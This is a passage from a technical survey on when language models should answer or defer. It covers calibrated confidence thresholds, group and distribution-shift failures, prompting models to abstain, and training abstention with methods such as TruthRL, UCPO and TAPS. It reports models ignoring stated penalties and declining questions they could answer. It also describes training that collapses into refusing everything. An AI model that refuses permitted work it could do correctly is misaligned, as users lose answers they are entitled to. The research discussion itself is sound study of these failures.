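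No combination passed with a 10% limit, largely because the calibration sets were small. The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average, and Shen corrected for testing each one. At the resulting significance level of 0.25% per test, a threshold that releases all 200 calibration answers can pass only if at most 8 of them (4%) are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.2% on the ARC test questions, which is below the limit, but 200 questions are too few to establish that. Failing to get a guarantee is therefore not evidence that a model exceeds the limit.

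### Different groups of users and questions

A threshold can keep the overall error rate below a limit while the error rate for one group exceeds it, as in the earlier example of rare diseases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found this pattern to varying degrees in five datasets. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model deferred more.

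Models can be confidently wrong when they learn shortcuts. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It can then confidently miss fluid in patients who have no tube, and these are the patients who may still need treatment.

The paper also proves that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and worsens it if it starts below. Training the models to perform similarly across groups under forced commitment largely solved the problem, but this requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

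Salem and colleagues tested what happens when the mix of questions changes. They set a threshold for three small language models on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, to limit errors to 10% of the answers given. They then made half the test questions hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

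Those difficulty levels came from the same confidence score that the gate used, which could have exaggerated the effect. With levels based on another model's score, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Even with no change in the mix, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets. Their method also tries 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons, and each test set is small enough that its measured error rate can exceed 10% by chance.

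Their proposed method sets thresholds for each group and for broader categories, and divides the 5% among them. A question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader one. Errors then stayed within the limit in every trial for Qwen and Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

Most of that improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to give the same coverage as the group method, it protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. However, they found that coverage by first running the group method on the test questions.

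Guarantees for many groups also need much more data. Priye and colleagues calculate that with 50 groups and a true error rate of 5%, each group needs 450 released answers for an 80% chance of meeting a 10% limit. At a true rate of 9%, each needs 13,407. With a 20% limit, a Qwen2.5-14B agent that chooses software tools reached 79% coverage under one overall guarantee and 41% under a separate guarantee for each of four groups.

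A group with too little data or a high error rate may get almost no answers. In Priye and colleagues' test on 18 kinds of assistant requests, fewer than six kinds on average had any certified answers. An operator can merge small groups to get a guarantee, but the merged group's error rate may again hide a high error rate in one of the original groups.

### When the questions or the model change

These guarantees do not extend to questions unlike those used for calibration. Shen applied ARC thresholds, meant to keep errors below 20%, to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 95.9% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

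A threshold set on harder questions can instead cause needless deferral on easier ones. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark to ARC, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when they set the threshold on ARC itself. They recovered the lost coverage with 500 graded ARC questions, but could not certify any threshold with 25.

A change in who uses the system can raise the error rate even if the model and the questions within each group stay the same. In the rare-disease example, 20% of questions were about rare diseases and 17% of released answers were wrong. If half the questions were about rare diseases, 25% of the answers released at the same threshold would be wrong.

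Changing the model or its prompt can change the scores. In Salem and colleagues' tests, asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering raised the error rate from 7.3% to 20.3% at the old threshold. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference. An operator can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so each new model version or prompt needs a new calibration.

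*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers systems whose operator may not know which configuration is running. One of its methods calibrates a threshold for each configuration and uses the most cautious one. In a gate, this would keep wrong answers below a set share of all inputs, because raising the threshold never adds wrong answers. It might not keep the error rate among answered inputs below a limit.

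If the mix of questions is the only thing that has changed, the operator can reweight the old calibration data to match the new mix. Priye and colleagues tested this on assistant requests, with a target of 90% accuracy among answers. When 30% of requests fell outside the topics the system handled, accuracy dropped to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true proportions raised accuracy to 93.5%, at 45.5% coverage, but reweighting with estimated proportions raised it to only 86.7%.

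Reweighting cannot help when the questions stay the same but the right answers change, as when a country elects a new leader. When Priye and colleagues simulated this, a mild shift required newly graded answers and roughly halved coverage. When the shift was twice as large, no threshold passed.

### What monitoring can detect

An operator can track the deferral rate, the confidence scores and the subjects of questions without knowing the correct answers. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to recalibrate, but some harmful changes don't affect any of them.

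In tests of language models that choose among fixed categories, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) changed how often each category was correct. Every detector based on confidence or on representations of the input missed the change. A simple statistical test on how often the model chose each category caught it in 95% to 99% of cases. That test has no direct equivalent for free-text answers because they have no fixed categories to count.

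If the correct answers change but the questions and the model's replies stay the same, only new grades can reveal the change, and with a small sample this takes a long time. When Priye and colleagues graded 5% of the traffic, their monitor detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Larger changes are also easy to miss. Suppose the error rate among answers doubles from 5% to 10%, and the operator grades 100 released answers a week. An alarm set to go off at 10 errors would give a false alarm in about 3% of weeks before the change. Once the rate had doubled, it would go off in only 55% of weeks. Until the alarm went off, users would keep receiving answers under a guarantee that no longer held.

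## Whether models defer on their own confidence

An operator who doesn't want to run threshold software can leave the decision to answer or defer to the model. The prompt either offers a way to decline or states how sure the model must be before it answers. For this to work, the model has to withhold the answers it is least sure of, and the right number of them. Experiments suggest that models are much better at picking which answers to withhold than at judging how many.

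### Offering the choice

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested in four phases whether models defer based on their own confidence. The study converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with four options each. For example, a question about who won an engineering award in 2010 offers the winner, a similar name, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

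In Phase 1, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to pick one of four options, and it got 63.7% of the questions right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on a separate set of questions. Phase 2 repeated the Phase 1 questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered.

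The Phase 1 confidence, measured when GPT-4o had no option to decline, predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. GPT-4o declined half the time at a confidence of about 77%. Around that point, the chance of declining changed gradually, falling by about 12 points for a 10-point rise in confidence.

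As in Kumaran's experiment with ratings, stated confidence helped predict the decision even after accounting for token probability, this time in all four models the paper analyses. It again separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.55 for GPT-4o compared with 0.75.

| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Declined in Phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions | Implied accuracy of declined answers | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
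|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.5% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 65.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 58.7% | 68% |

The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the paper's counts of right, wrong and declined answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures that don't match those counts.

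### What the free choice cost

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 5.4 points higher than when it had to answer every question. If its answers were the same in both phases, declining reduced its right answers from 63.7 to 30.0 per 100 questions, so 33.7/56.6 = 59.5% of the declined answers would have been right.

By the break-even rule, the free choice therefore beat answering everything only if the required confidence was above 59.5%, and beat declining everything only if it was below 69.1%. If declining scores 0, those limits correspond to penalties of about 1.5 and 2.2 points per error. With a penalty of 1, forced commitment scores 27.4 points per 100 questions and the free choice scores 16.6. With a penalty of 3, the free choice scores −10.2, which is worse than the 0 from declining every question.

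The range is narrow because GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to decline. On the same assumption, it declined 63% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right.

The assumption is only roughly true. On 18% of the questions, the option GPT-4o chose in Phase 1 no longer ranked highest among the four in Phase 2. In all four models, such changes were more common on the questions the model declined, which are the ones this calculation depends on. If GPT-4o's new top-ranked options were less accurate than its original choices, the 59.5% is too high.

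The Phase 2 prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and advised the model that it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o may have declined some questions because it suspected a trick, so 77% is its cutoff under a misleading and very cautious prompt. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of questions under the same prompt, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

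### Steering the decision from inside

A correlation between confidence and declining doesn't show that one causes the other. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering over declining, and over 25 where that preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction they could add to the model's activations, or subtract from them, while it worked on 500 other questions.

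Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%. The extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, so the answers Gemma withheld were only somewhat less accurate than the ones it gave.

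The paper attributes 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the steering effect itself. The paper's measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, and Gemma always output its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was the most probable option. This guarantees a strong link between the measure and the decision.

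The steering direction has a similar problem, because it came from a contrast between answering and declining. The experiment shows convincingly that an internal direction controls how often Gemma declines, but less clearly that this direction represents confidence in being right rather than just readiness to answer.

### Giving the model a number

In Phase 4, the prompt stated a threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. It told the model to silently estimate the chance that its answer was right, answer if that chance was above the threshold, and otherwise output "5" to ask an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. All four models declined to answer more often at higher thresholds.

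For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it declined half the time was approximately

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in per cent. For a model that obeyed the instruction, T₅₀ would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already declined half the time when the threshold was 46%, and at 60% confidence it did so when the threshold was only about 10%. Moon points out that it declined 47% of the questions at the 10% threshold. With four options, no threshold below 25% should cause any deferrals.

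The oracle may explain some of this caution. It is always correct, so a model aiming for a correct final answer would always do better to defer to it, whatever the stated threshold.

At 80% confidence, T₅₀ was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The paper calls DeepSeek essentially well calibrated in this respect, but DeepSeek's response to the threshold was very gradual. According to the fitted curve, at a fixed confidence, the threshold would have to rise by about 109 points to raise DeepSeek's chance of declining from 20% to 80%, and the scale has only 100 points. The corresponding rise is 86 points for GPT-4o and 46 for Gemma, while an obedient model would switch from answering to declining at a single threshold. The accuracy of GPT-4o's answers accordingly rose by only about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

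Gemma's deferral rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. Thirteen of them got Gemma to decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the main experiment used one that got it to decline all of them. Gemma's main results therefore come from a prompt chosen for how strongly the model responded to it. An operator who writes one prompt and doesn't test it could get almost no deferrals.

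### Heavy penalties with little effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated a penalty for wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold. Their test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "ABSTAIN", and deducts the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0 to 100 points. With a 10-point penalty, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers, and with a 100-point penalty, at least 99% sure.

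The experiment covered ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

This greatly reduced scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The paper divides each score by one plus the penalty, so that results at different penalties are comparable and a model that gets everything wrong scores close to −1 at high penalties. With penalties of 10 or more, the ten models averaged between −0.52 and −0.86, whereas declining every question would have scored 0.

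Every model scored higher, by 0.31 to 0.69, when the researchers ignored its decision and applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. All ten still scored below 0, so they would have done better to answer nothing. Much of the gain may come from answering fewer questions, because the stated confidences were far too high. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points. On GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were far more accurate, the gains averaged over all penalties were only 0.02 to 0.16.

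The prompt may have encouraged answering, since it asked each model to "Provide your best answer". The researchers also tried a version that told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident enough, which made almost no difference. However, that version still asked for a best answer, so the two instructions may have conflicted.

Two earlier papers report similar findings. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that telling models about the risk changed their scores only slightly. According to Moon, the models in that paper did refuse more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own or split it into steps.

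### Rewarding "I don't know"

Prompting had a much larger effect in *I-CALM*. Besides stating payoffs, *I-CALM* prompts the model to rate its confidence and gives it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model answers "I don't know", it is prompted again for its best guess. These guesses provide a measure of how often the withheld answers would have been right, which has to be assumed for GPT-4o's free choice.

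GPT-5 mini answered questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works. With a plain prompt it answered 97% of them, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of those were wrong. Counting the forced guesses, the overall error rate was about 54% with the plain prompt and 55% with the full one, so the improvement came from better selection of which answers to give. With the full prompt, the model withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its right answers, and about 80% of the guesses it withheld were wrong.

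Its cutoff was still too low for the payoffs, which require 70% confidence. Only 64.5% of the released answers were right, and the policy scored about 0.34 points per question. Answering everything would have scored about −0.10, and always saying "I don't know" would have scored 0.40.

GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs only loosely, even when they were made more extreme. Without the principles, 42% of its released answers were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left that error rate almost unchanged, and the model still answered 69% of the questions, although answering was now worthwhile only if it was more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate much more, to 28.5%. Declining then earned forty times as much as a right answer, so the model should have declined every question, but the paper's figures imply that it still answered about 43% of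 them.

GPT-5 mini deferred less when the prompt included the confidence rating. When the researchers removed only the rating, the model answered just 25% of the questions and withheld many more right answers.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. The four-phase study mostly shows which questions a model declines, and these tend to be the ones it has low confidence on. RiskEval shows that the number of questions declined barely changes with the stakes. GPT-5 mini showed both patterns in *I-CALM*. It chose fairly well which answers to withhold, but a hundredfold increase in the penalty did not change how often it withheld them.

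The abstention rate does change with how the prompt offers the option to decline. Moon tested the effect of this wording separately from that of the threshold in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75% and the scoring rule, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. When the prompt had a sentence that only permitted abstaining and gave no threshold, the rate was 55%.

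How each study offered the option to decline probably accounts for much of the gap between them. The four-phase study included declining as a numbered choice in a short list, and *I-CALM* rewarded it. RiskEval mentioned it in the scoring rule and then asked for the best answer.

A model might also ignore a threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. Moon tested this by telling the models the probability that their answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (the choice ignores the threshold) to 1 (the choice follows it), the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively, so being able to compare a given probability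 with a threshold was evidently not enough.

None of Moon's models had more than 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may respond more. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that always abstains. GPT-5 mini may also be a partial exception in RiskEval. It probably declined a sizeable minority of the Humanity's Last Exam questions at high penalties, because its score there is higher than its low accuracy would have produced if it had answered everything.

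The studies also used different questions, and no model went through all three set-ups, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the prompts. An operator is safer assuming that a threshold in a prompt works as a vague request for caution. Finding the actual deferral rate requires testing that exact prompt.

### Early commitment inside the model

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism that could explain why models answer when they shouldn't. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions they used had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the information needed to answer.

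Just before the model writes its first word, they take the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer and subtract the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had a good deal of information about which were answerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

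The researchers looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer, the two kinds of component that make up these models. They trained the gates to widen the margin on answerable questions and reduce it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. Components whose gates resisted the pressure mattered to the decision. These made up only 2% to 12% of all components, with a median of 5.2%.

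The components that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The later components often push in the right direction, but too weakly to reverse the margin that has already built up. Multiplying their output by 1,000 still left the models answering about as many unanswerable questions as before. Amplifying the components that favour answering by a factor of 10 almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

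A small classifier trained on the activations of these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The activations evidently contained information that the models did not use in their decisions. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about stated confidence.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary deferral. A model can often detect from the text that a question is unanswerable, for example when it concerns an unknowable future or its passage omits the key fact. But a question about an obscure person's birthday looks the same whether or not the model knows the date. The circuit may therefore be better at detecting unanswerable questions than gaps in the model's own knowledge.

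### Current public models

The benchmark AA-Omniscience shows how recent models behave when a prompt simply asks for caution. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is

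100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. This is the net score from earlier, with its 50% threshold.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

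Scores have risen a lot since then, even though version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The site also gives a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon it was 11%. Together with the net scores, these figures give the approximate results per 100 questions.

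| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It would score higher if the penalty for each error were less than about half a point, so the ranking depends on the penalty. Without matched coverage, the comparison doesn't show which model's confidence better predicts its errors.

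Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that a current model can withhold a large share of its doubtful answers when given only a general instruction to be careful. But every model gets the same prompt, which doesn't mention the size of the penalty for errors. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Carbon would answer more often if the penalty were small, or less often if it were ten times as large.

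## Training the model to defer, or filtering its answers afterwards

A prompt gives an operator little control over how often a model defers, but two other methods are more reliable. One is to train the model to output "I don't know" in place of its weaker answers. The other is to let the model answer everything and use a separate scorer to select which answers to release.

### How each design works

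A filter applies the confidence threshold outside the model, so an operator can change the threshold without retraining. The model also still produces the answers that the filter withholds, so the operator can grade them or pass them on to the recipient.

A model trained to defer decides for itself whether to defer as it writes. In an early method called *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model once on every training question and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then built training examples that each contained the question, the reference answer and either "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model answers a question and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. An operator can treat "unsure" as a deferral.

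The labels describe the model as it was before training. The "unsure" examples also contain the right answers, so the model may learn some of the facts it is being trained to mark as unsure. Even so, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did in 10 of 12 comparisons. The paper also reports that learning uncertainty in training worked better than filtering test answers by uncertainty, which is early evidence for the training approach.

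Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels by grading the answers that the model currently gives. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, had the model write a group of responses to each question. A right answer earned 1 point, a deferral 0 and a wrong answer −1. The method then computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Since a deferral earns 0, its advantage is positive when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and negative when it has more right ones. This is the 50% break-even rule for a penalty of 1, with the group's own accuracy in place of p.

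If deferrals earned −1 like errors, the model would learn nothing from a group with one deferral and one wrong answer, because their rewards would be equal. If a group included a right answer, the model would learn to defer less. The table shows how each reward affected Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
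| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 for right, −1 for everything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL (1, 0, −1) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL more than halved the errors and produced more right answers. Compared with the model trained for accuracy alone, it gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A filter on the accuracy-trained model would match that result if it withheld about 24 answers per 100 questions and only 16% of the withheld answers were right.

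The trained deferral carried over fairly well to other material. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same kind of model deferred on only 2.7% of questions, and its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels deferred on 91.3% of the same questions.

### When the reward for deferring is fixed

The group mean is a poor baseline when a model is very strong or very weak on the training questions. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a right answer earns 1, and a deferral earns a fixed reward in between. A deferral has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's average. Strong models have high averages, so training discourages even sensible deferrals, while weak models can easily earn reward by deferring on every question.

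*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in mathematics. Qwen3-8B, which got about 75% of the test problems right, hardly ever deferred. Llama-3.1-8B started at 19% accuracy, and with a deferral reward of 0.5 or more, its deferral rate rose to 100% during training. The reward partly explains this, because the model's chance of solving most of those problems was below the break-even probability. But the model also stopped attempting problems it could have solved.

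UCPO's remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only with each other. A deferral gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and deferrals in the group. With two right, four wrong and two deferrals out of eight, γ is 0.42, so deferring gets a substantial push. With five right, one wrong and two deferrals, it is only 0.04. With one right, one wrong and six deferrals, it is −0.34, and training pushes the model back towards answering.

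On the mathematics tests, this raised Llama's accuracy on the problems it answered from 19.1% to 28.5% without the collapse. But the method discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. The model therefore learns nothing about deferring from questions it always gets wrong, even though those are the questions on which it should most clearly defer.

### Better answers or better deferrals

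Training changes a model's answers as well as its deferrals, so a lower error rate doesn't show that the model has become better at deferring. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* supplied the earlier comparison of a cautious and a bold model, separate the two effects exactly. At coverage c,

selective risk = r₀/c − g − d × (1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers every question. The answering gain g is the number of errors the method corrected, minus the number of right answers it changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of answers given. The share of deferred questions that the starting model would have got wrong is d. At a fixed coverage, r₀ and c are the same for every method applied to the same model, so a method can lower the risk only by raising g or d.

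In the worked example, r₀ is 34%, and the gate at 80% coverage withholds 20 answers, of which 14 are wrong. The formula gives 0.34/0.8 − 0 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 25%, as before. If training had also corrected six of the 80 released answers and made two correct ones wrong, g would be 4/80, or 5 percentage points, and the risk would fall to 20%.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with three filters on the untrained model, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They set each filter's threshold to match TruthRL's coverage.

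| Method | Deferred questions that the starting model got wrong (d) | Answering gain (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on average log-probability | 59.47% | about 0 |
| Filter on P(True) | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Filter on semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07 points |

Compared with filtering by the weakest confidence score, TruthRL seems to have learned a great deal about when to defer. Compared with filtering by semantic entropy, it is no better at deferring on average, but its answers are more accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, TruthRL had an error rate of 16.2% at 72.7% coverage, compared with 22.1% for the semantic-entropy filter. The filter's deferrals were slightly better, so TruthRL's lower error rate came entirely from its more accurate answers.

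### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If the advantage lies in the answers, an operator can get it from ordinary accuracy training and use a filter to defer. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The first stage is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second stage fits a confidence score to the trained model and applies a threshold.

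TAPS was compared with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, with every method trained from the same starting models on the same questions. The table gives mean error rates at each trained method's coverage, using a probe for the filter's score. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for deferring.

| Trained method | Its own error rate | Filter on the untrained model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
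| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS made fewer errors on average than all three, by 1.5 points against TruthRL, 8.1 against R-Tuning and 9.4 against UCPO. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. UCPO did worst on PopQA, where its version of Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong. One reason may be that UCPO discards groups with no right answer.

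The result against TruthRL is much closer. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where it was ahead by 5.05 points. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B together, TruthRL was ahead by 0.30 points. With Llama on PopQA, TruthRL's standard version had an error rate of 27.9%, compared with 30.8% for TAPS. A language model graded the outputs and agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300, so a gap of a fraction of a point means little. TAPS therefore seems roughly equal to TruthRL on two models and better on one.

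Accuracy training raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but for Llama it often made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator may therefore have to refit the score after training, as well as recalibrate the threshold.

### Why trained deferral rates are hard to adjust

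TAPS can also change its coverage by moving the threshold, while TruthRL has to be retrained for each new level. Even retraining had little effect on coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with deferral rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which by the break-even rule should answer when confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In eight of nine settings, the three coverages were within 5 percentage points of one another. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, they were 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

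In a further test, the model answered nearly every question when the reward for deferring was −1, the same as for an error. Raising that reward to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, and raising it further made little difference. A reward of −0.9 should make a model defer only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right.

Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. When a group contains only wrong answers and deferrals, its rewards have two values, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the size of the difference between them. A deferral that scores 0.1 more than an error then gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 more. Only groups that also include a right answer retain some information about the size of the reward.

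Deferral rates varied more in Wei and colleagues' own experiment on CRAG, where the same three rewards produced rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. They recommend the middle reward because it gave the highest net score, but that score gives deferrals 0 points. If a deferral is worth 0.5, the version trained with that reward comes out ahead, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Adding a filter to a model that already defers can only reduce coverage, because the filter has no answer to release where the model has written "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B. The combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but usually did worse than TAPS near TruthRL's original coverage.

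### Collapse into refusing everything

A more serious failure is that the model stops answering altogether. With a penalty of 3 in the worked example, answering everything scores −36, answering nothing scores 0, and the best policy scores 24. If a model drifts from answering everything to answering nothing, its score rises steadily, so the training curve suggests improvement while coverage falls to zero.

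Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why training can get stuck there. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question and v the log-odds of p. Training usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, whose log-odds were v₀. For a penalty L and a probability q of being right, each update changes v in proportion to

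p(1 − p) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)].

The bracket contains the expected score for answering and the pull back towards the original model. The factor in front multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So once a model has nearly stopped answering, the reward for right answers and the pull towards the original model both have little effect.

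In their theory, this collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited set of parameters, and deferring is an action the model chooses during training. If each question had its own v, training would settle close to Chow's rule. With shared parameters, training on the many questions the model gets wrong also makes it less likely to answer those it gets right.

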